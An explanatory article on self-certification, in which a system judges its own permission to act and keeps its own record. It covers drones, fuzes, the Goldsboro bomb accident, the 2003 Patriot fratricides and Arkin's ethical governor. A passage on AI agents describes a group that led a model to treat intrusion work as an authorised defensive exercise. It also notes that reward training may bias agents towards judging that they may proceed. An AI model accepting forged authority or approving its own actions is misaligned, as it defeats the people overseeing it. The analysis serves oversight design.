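# Self-certification of permission and trigger conditions by autonomous agents and reporting systems

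## Permission, trigger conditions and who judges them

Many machines may act only when certain conditions hold. An artillery fuze arms only once the shell is clear of the gun, an air-defence battery fires when its radar tracks an incoming missile, and an accounting program pays an invoice after a manager has approved it. In a growing number of systems, the machine that acts also checks whether the conditions hold and afterwards records what it did. This is called self-certification. It occurs in weapons, military reporting and AI systems that act on a user's behalf, and engineers, lawyers and security specialists have mostly dealt with it separately.

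### One drone, five conditions

Suppose a commander sends out a patrol drone that carries a weapon. Under her order the drone may strike only

- inside an area marked on the map,
- before 14:00,
- against a radar that is emitting,
- if expected civilian harm is not excessive, and
- while her release, meaning her permission to use the weapon, is in force.

The drone is invented, but it resembles real weapons. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes "bounded search weapons" that search for a type of target within a set area. Its *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) gives the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, as an example. LOCAAS could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. Area, duration and target type are the usual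 limits on such weapons, so the first three items in the commander's order are ordinary.

To determine whether a target lies inside the marked area, a drone gets its own coordinates from a satellite receiver, measures the target's range and bearing with its sensors, and compares the result with a stored boundary. Each step has some error, which anyone with a second instrument can look for. But the stored boundary is a copy of one the commander drew, and if she redraws hers after take-off, the drone will still use the old one, however accurately it locates the target.

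Checking the deadline requires only a clock, but clocks drift, and people set them to the wrong time zone. A drone that takes both its time and its position from the same satellite signals can get both wrong at once.

For the radar, a receiver picks up pulses and a program matches them against the library. The receiver detects the emission directly, but identifying its source as an enemy air-defence radar, rather than a decoy or a similar set on a merchant ship, is an inference from the match and can be wrong. There is still a factual answer, and more or better sensors make the drone more likely to get it right.

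The condition on civilian harm is harder to judge. A camera can count the people near the radar, and a blast model can use the count to estimate likely casualties. Then someone has to weigh the casualties against the military value of destroying the radar, and no instrument can measure whether they are excessive. The value depends on what the radar protects, what the commander plans for the afternoon and whether she has another way to do the job. Two careful officers can read the same pictures correctly and still disagree. The commander could replace the weighing with a rule, such as no strike if anyone is within 300 metres, and the drone could check that rule more or less well. But she would then have done the weighing herself, in the morning, for the situations she had in mind. The rule would allow a strike if a hospital's power supply were next to the radar with nobody nearby, even though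 the harm to civilians might be excessive.

The remaining condition is the commander's release. She gives it at noon, and the drone stores the message. At 13:10 she withdraws it because friendly troops have moved into the area, but the radio link is down. The withdrawal doesn't change the drone's position, clock, radar receiver or stored message, yet the condition no longer holds. Better sensors would not help, because the condition depends only on the commander's decision. The drone can learn of that decision only through messages, which report what she had decided when she sent them. A digital signature would prove who sent the message and that nobody had altered it, but not that she still stands by it.

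In computer security, this gap between checking and acting is called "time of check to time of use". In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci, Caballero and Karp argue that the same problem affects authority, which may be valid when granted but lapse before a system acts on it. Frequent checking narrows the gap, but they concede that a race between withdrawal and use is unavoidable. For example, the commander can withdraw permission while her last confirmation is still on its way.

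So the order contains conditions of three kinds:

- A *physical condition* is a fact about the world that a sensor can register. The area, the deadline and the emission are physical.
- An *authority condition* becomes true only through another party's decision. The release is one.
- An *evaluative condition* calls for weighing, as "not excessive" does.

Real orders mix these kinds of condition, and commanders often use a physical condition as a stand-in for an authority condition. The 14:00 limit in this order is probably an example. Nothing about the radar changes at 14:00; the commander chose that time because she did not want to vouch for her decision any later. Bucci and colleagues likewise treat expiry dates as an engineering control that limits how long a stale permission can do damage, and insist that authority should still end when the reasons for it end. The same problem arose with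 LOCAAS. According to CNAS, Pentagon leaders feared that the risk of attacking the wrong target would grow with the search area or flight time. A data link to an operator could have addressed this, but it would have cost more and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit. The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it.

### Permission, trigger and gate

A *permission condition* must be true for an actor to be authorised to act. A *trigger condition* starts the action when it occurs. People easily confuse the two because one fact can serve as both. Here the radar does, because its emission starts the attack and it is the only target the order permits.

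The trigger condition and the permission can each be met without the other. On one afternoon, a radar begins to emit at 13:20, two kilometres outside the marked area, so the trigger has occurred but the permission is missing. On another, the drone circles inside the area with the release in force and no civilians in sight. Everything else the order requires is in place, but nothing starts because no radar comes on.

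The *gate* is the step that checks the conditions and either allows or stops the action. For the drone, it may be a few lines of code between detection and weapon release, a mechanical interlock, or an officer at a console.

Errors about the trigger and errors about permission have different consequences. If the drone's software mistakes a weather radar for its trigger, the gate can still stop the strike. If the gate works from a wrong permission, no later check can stop it. A trigger also only has to occur once, whereas permission has to remain valid until the weapon can no longer be recalled. For this reason, US policy on autonomous weapons says that a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator.

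### Judging, acting and recording

Any strike that is permitted only under certain conditions involves three jobs: judging whether the conditions hold, carrying out the strike, and recording what happened and on what grounds. If a crewed aircraft flies the patrol, three people could do these jobs. A controller on the ground clears the attack, the pilot releases the weapon, and a clerk in the operations room logs the clearance and the time. If the pilot bombs the wrong side of the boundary, the pilot's account will not match the controller's, and an investigator can start from that discrepancy.

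If the drone does all three jobs, one computer judges the conditions, releases the weapon and logs at 13:41 that all five conditions were met. If the position fix is wrong by three kilometres, the strike lands outside the area but the log records it as inside, because both relied on the same fix. The investigator then finds a complete and consistent record of a permitted strike.

In *self-certification*, the system that a gate is meant to control also judges whether the gate's conditions hold, acts on that judgement and keeps the record. The only evidence that the conditions hold is therefore the system's own judgement or record.

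Whether a drone certifies itself depends on where the evidence comes from, not on how many computers are involved. If the gate moves to a ground station that approves each strike after reading the position the drone reports, the drone still certifies its own position, because both computers and both logs rely on the same position fix. Each condition also needs to be assessed separately, since the same drone might self-certify its position while an officer confirms the release by radio a few seconds before the strike.

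Designers of access-control software routinely separate two of these jobs. A policy decision point determines whether an action is permitted, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision. Bucci and colleagues argue that when the two merge, the decision point loses the boundary that protected it, and the record no longer reliably separates what was decided from what was enforced. Reviewers then can't tell an authorised action from one that bypassed the decision. They argue from how such systems are built, and their draft has no figures on how often this happens. The mechanism is the same as in the drone's log, though, and it does not require an attack on the system.

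The worry is much older than computers, and lawyers know it as the principle *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one should be judge in their own case". In 1610 the English judge Edward Coke applied it to the London College of Physicians, which had fined and imprisoned the doctor Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence. Coke held that the college could not be judge, officer and party at once, partly because it kept half of the fines.

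Offices and banks turned the same idea into a rule called *separation of duties*. One person approves a payment, another sends the money, and a third keeps the ledger. Fraud then takes at least two people, and someone else may catch an honest mistake.

The rule guards against temptation, but it also deals with a lack of evidence. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties may be honest, but the law removes him anyway, partly because nobody else could tell. A drone gains nothing from striking, so it has no temptation to guard against. The problem of evidence remains, because when one faulty input produces both the decision and the record, the record cannot show that the decision was wrong. Something like temptation may also arise in some AI systems, since developers train them by rewarding finished tasks, which could bias their judgement towards finding that they may go ahead.

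### What self-certification is not

Commanders routinely hand judgements to machines. CNAS describes American forces as having long ago given their weapons a proxy for the last stage of an attack, especially against targets beyond the line of sight. This is *delegated discretion*, in which a person knowingly transfers a judgement, within limits, and answers for having done so.

Whether the drone is self-certifying depends on what the condition is. If the commander's order means "strike whatever your software classifies as an emitting radar", the classification is the condition, and a strike on a good decoy is within her permission. She accepted that error when she accepted the software, although whether she should have may be a legal question. If the order means "strike only emitting radars", the condition is a fact about the target, and the classification is only evidence of it. Where no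 other evidence exists, the drone is certifying itself. A strike on the decoy is outside the permission, even though the log will record it as permitted.

Orders seldom specify which of the two is meant. The commander's fourth condition, on civilian harm, leaves open who should weigh that harm. Self-certification often results from this kind of omission. Nobody decided that the drone should make the judgement, but no one else was in a position to make it, and the software had to return some value before the gate could open.

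The distinction also matters when a person is supposed to supervise the machine. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a fielded system exercises before anyone can step in. He argues that when a system acts by default and a human only notionally supervises it, any action it finishes before the human can step in was in practice taken without authority. That is true if the commander relied on the supervisor to stop bad shots, because then she never handed the judgement over. It is less clear if she switched an air-defence battery to automatic mode during a mass raid, knowing that it would fire faster than her crew could follow. In that case she authorised the shots, within the limits she set, and gave up most of her chance to stop them.

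*Malfunction* is a separate case. If a relay sticks and the weapon falls off the drone at 12:30, no gate opened and no system judged anything. The log will probably show a release with no decision before it. In the case of the withdrawn release, every part worked. The receiver received what reached it, the gate checked the stored message, and the strike followed the design. Bucci and colleagues call the software version "ghost execution", in which the credential is valid and the check passes, but the purpose behind the permission has ended and no component holds that information.

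The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines "failure" broadly enough to include malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. Its term "unintended engagement" covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, whatever the cause. These categories are sensible for counting bad outcomes, but less useful for explaining why the record looked fine, because they group a stuck relay with an outdated permission.

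### Autonomous weapons and AI agents

The same directive gives the American definition of an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 text dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

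By that test the patrol drone is an autonomous weapon system, because its order specifies a type of target and lets the drone choose the individual radar. If the commander had chosen one radar at a known site, the same drone with the same software would be semi-autonomous. The definition depends on who selects the target and doesn't specify who judges the permission. A semi-autonomous missile can rely entirely on its own receiver to establish that it is inside the permitted area, while a ground radar can check an autonomous drone's position without using any data from the drone's receiver.

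The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that international forums had agreed on no definition of autonomous weapons, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that the term still has no settled meaning. The American definition may change soon. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The revision was still under way after United Nations talks in Geneva in early September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, in which the Romanian newspaper Adevărul relayed the Washington Post's reporting. In *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the new definition should cover software that picks targets and directs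 munitions as well as the munitions themselves.

Some of that software may come to include *AI agents*, which are language models that take actions through software tools. A language model by itself only produces text, so a developer gives it a list of tools, for instance to search files, run code, send messages or change a database. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces its next output, and the loop repeats until the task is done.

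The three kinds of condition apply to software agents with little change. An agent might be told to delete old records from a test database before the maintenance window closes, provided that nobody still needs them and the owner's approval still stands. A program can check the database's name and the time directly, and these are the closest software equivalents of physical conditions. Deciding whether anybody still needs the records requires judgment. The approval depends on the owner, who may have withdrawn it in a message the agent has not received.

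The gate can be in the surrounding program, which checks each request before carrying it out, using information the model did not supply. Or the developer can write the conditions into the model's instructions and leave the model to apply them, so that the model is its own gate. The second arrangement has a weakness that the drone lacks. The drone's position and its commander's release arrive through separate equipment, whereas the time, the owner's approval and a stranger's claim to speak for the owner all reach a language model as text in the same input. Oktenli's essay for the Modern War Institute describes an intrusion campaign, disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group led a model to treat the work as an authorised defensive exercise. He concludes that the binding check belongs outside the model, at the point of action. This is one author's opinion and he reports no test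 of it, but it follows from the model receiving all its evidence through one input. He also notes that a gate that checks one request at a time, wherever it sits, can pass hundreds of steps that are each permissible but add up to something nobody permitted.

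## Weapons that sense their own trigger conditions

Armies accepted self-certification by a machine long before they had computers, in the fuze that sets off the explosive in a shell. Once the shell has left the gun, nobody can signal to the fuze whether the shell has gone far enough to explode safely, so the fuze has to determine this from the forces acting on it.

### How a fuze arms itself

An artillery fuze contains a small, sensitive detonator and a mechanism that separates it from the larger charge it sets off. In a common mechanical design, the detonator sits in a metal rotor turned out of line with the charge, so that if it went off in storage, the blast would hit steel instead. Two locks hold the rotor in that position.

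Firing the gun accelerates the shell to several hundred metres per second within the barrel. The acceleration pushes every loose part of the fuze backwards with a force thousands of times its weight, an effect called setback, and this drives back a pin that frees the first lock. Dropping the shell off a truck also jolts it hard, but designers choose the pin's spring and travel so that a brief jolt won't move the pin far enough to free the lock.

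Meanwhile the spiral grooves in the barrel spin the shell, often at more than a hundred turns per second, and the spin throws the second lock outwards. This frees the rotor to turn, but a clockwork mechanism slows it so that the detonator comes into line only when the shell is well clear of the crew. The fuze is then armed, and impact sets it off.

Setback, spin and the delay are physical permission conditions, and impact is the physical trigger condition. The fuze certifies only that the shell has left a gun and travelled some distance, not that anyone was entitled to fire it. It would arm in the same way if the shell were aimed at the wrong village. The gun crew and its commander are responsible for the decision to fire.

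According to the briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. Second World War fuzes introduced the requirement for two independent "environments", the engineers' word for conditions a munition undergoes, such as acceleration or spin.

*MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017), the current text of the American military standard, requires a fuze to have at least two independent safety features, designed to minimise common-cause failures, in which one fault makes several checks go wrong together. The Pentagon confirmed the standard without a new revision in *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). Under guidance for designers, the failure or subversion of one feature must not affect the other, and the two must sense different environments. Velocity and acceleration don't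 count as different, presumably because both describe the same motion and a processor can calculate one from the other. Setback and spin do. A fall produces a jolt without spin, and a shell rolling down a ramp turns without setback.

Electronic fuzes need further rules because several safety features can share a chip or a program. No single fault may defeat the safety system before arming begins. Reviewers also prefer a guided munition to use separate sensors for steering and for arming. The patrol drone described earlier would not satisfy them because it used a single satellite position fix for every purpose.

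### Goldsboro, January 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber on airborne alert leaked fuel, went out of control and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about four megatons.

To drop such a bomb deliberately, the crew in the cockpit pulled a lanyard that removed safing pins from the rods connecting the bomb to the aircraft, and sent a 28-volt signal that turned a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". The fall triggered the remaining steps. As the bomb dropped, the rods slid out and started a small generator, which activated a battery and a timer. The parachute opened, and pressure switches closed as the bomb descended. When the timer ran out after 42 seconds, it activated a high-voltage battery. The landing crushed a switch in the nose, which gave the signal to fire.

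At Goldsboro, the bomb bay twisted as the aircraft broke apart, which drew the pins out of one bomb without anyone pulling the lanyard. The parachute opened, the timer ran its full length, and the nose switch sent its signal when the bomb hit the ground. The following month, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering of American nuclear weapons, wrote two reports on the accident. They concluded that once the pins were out the bomb "went through a normal sequence of events", and that only the switch in its "safe" position prevented a detonation. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, has published fuller versions of both reports.

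The sensors on that bomb correctly detected that it had left a bomber, fallen far enough and hit the ground. But nobody had decided to drop it, and only the arm/safe switch depended on such a decision.

Press reports counted the failures differently. DW's *Singularly assured destruction* (2013), for example, reported that three of four safety mechanisms had failed. A single event, the break-up, had supplied all the signs of a deliberate release, so these were not three separate pieces of bad luck. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a similar mistake in 1958. They called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because a weapon needed "four separate control mechanisms" to go off, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

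How much protection separate controls provide depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four controls fails once in a hundred crashes. If the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 100 million crashes. But if any crash bad enough to free the bomb defeats three of them at once, only the fourth can prevent a nuclear explosion, and it fails in one such crash in a hundred.

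People still dispute how close the bomb came to detonating. Parker F. Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during a break-up could have armed the bomb. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told officials in 1963 that a nuclear explosion had been averted by "the failure of two wires to cross".

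The other view is that the safety system's last barrier held. In an internal Sandia film, transcribed by the historian of science Wellerstein (2013) in *The final switch*, an engineer says that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed", and others that all but one switch had operated. Wellerstein also points out that the bomb had begun its regular firing sequence and would have fired its explosive charges in the normal way. He is answering readers who doubted the danger because an implosion bomb needs all its charges to fire at the same moment, which seldom happens in an accident.

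Both sides agree on what happened, so the dispute is about how likely the switch was to fail. The film mentions 30-odd other incidents in which a switch of this kind operated inadvertently. Nobody can turn that into a probability without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but it does show that the failure was not far-fetched. So does a second B-52 crash a few weeks later, at Yuba City in California. Its bombs had a newer switch, meant to keep the first battery dead until a crew armed the weapon. The battery in one of them came on anyway, and investigators suspected that a short circuit had bypassed the switch. Jones's short circuit was therefore more than a theoretical worry, although no nuclear explosion followed at Yuba City either.

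The second Goldsboro bomb could not have detonated, whatever the position of its switch. Its parachute never opened, and it hit the ground before its timer had run out, so the high-voltage battery never started. When a disposal team dug the switch out of the mud, the indicator pointed to "arm". The National Security Archive first announced that the bomb could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the switch contacts. Two days later the Archive updated its page to describe the bomb as "not close to detonation", but Free Government Information still carries the earlier wording.

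But the indicator had turned without any signal from the crew. A switch set to "safe" or "arm" records somebody's decision, but the switch is a physical object that a crash can alter. The first bomb's switch was better evidence than the pins or the pressure switches because falling does not by itself produce a 28-volt signal. It was still weak evidence because many wires in a bomber could supply that voltage.

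Sandia's investigators urged the Air Force to speed up a modification that removed the lanyards. A new cockpit switch, the T-380, required a second crew member to confirm the intention to release a bomb. Such a switch can keep a weapon safe when a crash imitates a release. For missiles, Sandia developed environmental sensing devices that closed the arming circuits only during launch, so a weapon can stay safe even if someone operates a switch by mistake. The engineers called these devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they "had no 'goof off' personnel", according to the National Security Archive. Later weapons also had code locks that stray voltage could not open.

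### The Patriot engagements of 2003

An air-defence system has to identify distant objects, usually with much less information than a fuze has about its own shell. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, and its computers sort the tracks into types and show them to the crew as symbols. It also uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which queries aircraft by radio. A friendly aircraft's transponder should send back a coded reply.

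During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery queried the aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and launched a missile that killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

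The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The computer had also applied its criteria correctly. Those criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

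The identification check failed at both the battery and the aircraft. The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but did not have the codes for the simpler Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before engine start and found it working, and an air-defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had not reported a problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado answered any query during the mission.

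An aircraft with a dead transponder had the same effect on the Patriot battery as an enemy missile, because neither replied to its queries. A missing sign leaves a lock in place in a fuze, but a missing reply counted in favour of firing at the battery. Engineers call a gate *fail-closed* if it blocks the action when a check cannot be made, and *fail-open* if it lets the action through. For friendly aircraft with broken transponders, this gate was fail-open. The designers could not simply have reversed it, because real anti-radiation missiles never reply, and a battery that always held fire without a reply would never defend itself against one.

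The crew could still have waited. The Ministry of Defence summary states that if they had, the Tornado would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed. But waiting would have meant trusting their own doubt over the symbol on the screen, and they could have been killed if the symbol was right. They had few grounds for doubt. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing which said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else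 in the sky "have atrophied".

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, instantly killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war and identified three shortfalls:

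- Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war.
- Air-defence systems did not share enough of what they knew, so that a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operation was largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft.

The board called for more operator control, a repair of Mode 4 and protected corridors for returning aircraft. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. A system set to fire less readily might have spared the three airmen but let a missile through.

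### False triggers when real targets are rare

Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not the condition it looks for is present, and the condition is present in one case out of 10,000. In 10,000 cases, the detector will nearly always find the single true one, but it will also go off in about 1% of the other 9,999. That makes about 100 false triggers for each true one, because the condition is absent in almost every case.

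In general, if a share *p* of cases are real, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and goes off by mistake in a share *f* of the rest, the probability that a given trigger is real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 0.0001, *s* at 0.99 and *f* at 0.01, the result is just under 1%.

The ratio of friendly to enemy flights over Iraq was almost as lopsided. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, and put the ratio at 4,000 to 1. In the table, each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake.

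| Case | Real targets | Other cases | True triggers | False triggers | False per true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook example, 99% right | 1 | 9,999 | about 1 | about 100 | 101 |
| Iraq 2003, if 99% right | 9 | 41,000 | about 9 | 410 | 46 |
| Iraq 2003, if 99.9% right | 9 | 41,000 | about 9 | 41 | 4.6 |
| Iraq 2003, as it happened | 9 | 41,000 | 9 | 2 | 0.2 |

Patriot was far more than 99% accurate. It hit two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005%. Even so, two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% fratricide rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory reports for Patriot in the war and calls unacceptable. Someone who read only a specification of 99.995% accuracy would not expect almost one engagement in five to be a mistake.

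Sorties are a crude measure of the opportunities for error, because many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several, each of which could have misidentified them. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, which would make the error rate per observation even lower. The share of engagements that went wrong does not depend on how these opportunities are counted.

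The nine real targets were also all ballistic missiles, whereas the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The board's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile. If none were in the air, every trigger in that category was false, however accurate the classification system. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related point about aircraft in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. With the Iraqi air force grounded, he said, there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". A rule against firing at aircraft would not have been enough, because in both cases the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. But he was right that the crews' commanders knew something about the base rate that the classification criteria did not reflect.

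The same detector can be safe or dangerous depending on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. With 500 of each, a detector that is right 99% of the time would produce 495 true triggers and five false ones. Patriot's automatic operation made sense for roughly this kind of battle.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If two such checks, each right 99% of the time, must agree before a battery fires, the false triggers in the Iraq example fall from 410 to about four, while nearly all nine missiles still set the system off. But the second check does not protect an aircraft if the same fault defeats both checks. Once the Tornado's transponder had failed, for example, a second query would also have gone unanswered.

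### What makes a self-sensed trigger defensible

Real launches are rare for a shell too, which may spend decades in depots and on trucks before it is fired. Its fuze can be trusted throughout that time because nothing that ordinarily happens in a depot combines the setback and spin of a firing. The signs of a launch barely overlap with those of other events, while the signs of a descending aircraft and an incoming missile overlap much more, at least on a radar screen and under broad criteria.

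A self-sensed trigger is therefore easiest to defend when the condition is physical and its signs are hard to produce in any other way. The weapon should require at least two such signs, from different sources, and stay safe if any is missing. It also helps if a wrong refusal does little harm. A fuze that fails to arm leaves a dud, which is dangerous to whoever finds it later but seldom decides a battle, whereas a Patriot battery that fails to fire may lose its crew. A person must also have already decided to use force, as the gun crew does, because the sensors cannot make that decision. Whoever sets the criteria needs to know how often the condition will actually occur where the weapon is going, and to change the criteria when that frequency changes.

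Critics can object that an accident or an enemy can imitate any physical sign. An accident did so at Goldsboro, and a test laboratory can spin a fuze. The objection is weaker for fuzes than for other weapons, because an enemy would first need to get hold of the shell and would rarely gain anything by simulating the firing of a shell in someone else's depot. Accidents do not adapt to the design, so engineers can study them and add a feature that responds to a different physical sign.

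This problem is more serious for a weapon that searches for targets. An enemy has good reason to imitate what the weapon looks for, for instance by setting out decoys, and can change the imitation once the weapon's criteria become known. Friendly forces can also match the criteria by accident. In a third incident in 2003, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile system. Tighter criteria reduce such mistakes, but they also make it easier for an enemy to avoid matching them. For example, a missile that flies like a landing aircraft might get through.

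Coded signals solve only part of the problem. A commander can send her own bomb a signal that no crash will produce by chance, and a friendly aircraft can send a reply that an enemy cannot forge. But an enemy missile will never identify itself, so an air-defence battery has to infer hostility from speed, course and the lack of a reply. A friendly aircraft with a failed transponder can appear hostile by all three measures.

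## Whether a machine may judge that force is permitted

The Patriot crews faced a question of fact, which was whether the object on the screen was an enemy missile. The law of war sets further conditions on an attack, and sensors can register only some of them. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, an attacker must distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Lawyers call these duties distinction, proportionality and precaution.

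Distinction comes closest to a physical condition. A camera can recognise a tank, but a soldier who is surrendering may look much like one who is not. Proportionality, the patrol drone's fourth condition, is evaluative because it requires judging whether civilian harm would be excessive. Precaution also requires weighing, because it depends on what else the attacker could have done, such as waiting an hour or using a smaller bomb.

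Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine may still determine, target by target, whether an attack is allowed. Their argument has four premises:

- The duties of the law of war fall on people, not on weapons.
- People can meet those duties in advance, by fixing the conditions under which a weapon may attack.
- A machine can check those conditions at least as reliably as a soldier under stress.
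- A machine can hold fire without risk to itself, so it can wait for better evidence when a soldier could not.

The premises about duties and advance conditions are legal and would make such a weapon permissible, while the practical premises about reliability and risk would make it preferable to a soldier.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, turned this argument into software. The US Army paid for the work, and Arkin delivered the final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, in September 2009. The best-known part of his design is the "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. When other software in the robot proposes an attack, the governor allows or blocks it before the weapon fires.

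The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as "the target is identified" or "the target is close to a cultural landmark". It then checks these statements against two lists of constraints. *Prohibitions* come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when its members may fire. *Obligations* come from the rules of engagement and the mission, and require the robot to attack certain targets. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) specified that every constraint needs both a logical form, which a program can evaluate, and a description in words.

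The governor allows an attack only if no prohibition forbids it and at least one obligation requires it. This is stricter than the law, which permits a soldier to attack any lawful target but does not require it. Arkin held that permission to kill was not enough and that the mission also had to require it.

| Situation | Prohibition found | Obligation found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy radar emitting inside the area | no | yes | goes on to the damage estimate |
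| The same radar next to a mosque on the map | yes | yes | holds fire |
| Army truck, which the order does not mention | no | no | holds fire |
| Radar next to a mosque that neither map nor camera shows | no | yes | goes on to the damage estimate |

The truck and the unseen mosque show that the rule treats missing information in two ways. The governor blocks an attack if no obligation requires it, so it is fail-closed for missing orders. But a prohibition blocks an attack only if the governor has evidence that the prohibition applies, so the governor is fail-open when a mosque is missing from the map.

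If the attack passes both lists, another program estimates the collateral damage. It searches combinations of weapon, aiming pattern and release position for one that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. Suppose a bomb has a 95% chance of destroying the radar and an expected toll of six civilians. A missile fired from the north has a 90% chance and an expected toll of two. Fired from the east, it has an 80% chance and an expected toll of zero. If the commander wants at least an 85% chance, the program selects the northern shot, as long as two deaths are within the limit for a target of that importance. If she accepts 80%, it selects the eastern one.

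The program's search for the least harmful way to attack the radar is useful, and a computer can do it faster than an officer. But people have already decided whether two deaths are excessive, because before the mission they fill in a table that sets the target's military importance and, with it, the harm they will accept.

According to Arkin and colleagues, when the governor intervenes, it must notify the robot's planning software, so that the robot can try something else, and warn the operator of a possible breach. The operator can override the governor by stopping an attack it allows or ordering one it refuses. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from making illegal attacks. The operator therefore makes the final decision, even when they want to break the rules, but overriding the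 governor creates a record they do not control.

Arkin also designed an "ethical adaptor", which works after a strike. If the damage exceeds the estimate, the adaptor raises a number he called guilt. When that number passes certain thresholds, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons. This limits how often a robot can repeat a mistake, if its sensors detect the damage.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. One was based on a 2006 incident in which an American drone photographed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in an Afghan cemetery and US officers decided not to attack. The simulated aircraft also held fire, because its list of prohibitions covered the cemetery. This showed that the program could apply its rules to inputs supplied by the simulation, but it never had to tell fighters from mourners or find the cemetery's boundary in a picture.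 Arkin told Hyman that researchers on such projects hand in their work and get little or no feedback, and that he did not know whether the Pentagon meant to use it.

### Whose duty it is

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* supports the first premise by arguing that the rules on distinction and proportionality bind persons, and that an object cannot have an obligation. The law therefore does not require a weapon to determine whether its target is lawful. A person must not use an autonomous weapon where she expects it to cause excessive civilian harm, and her duty to take precautions may become more demanding as the weapon's autonomous functions become more sophisticated.

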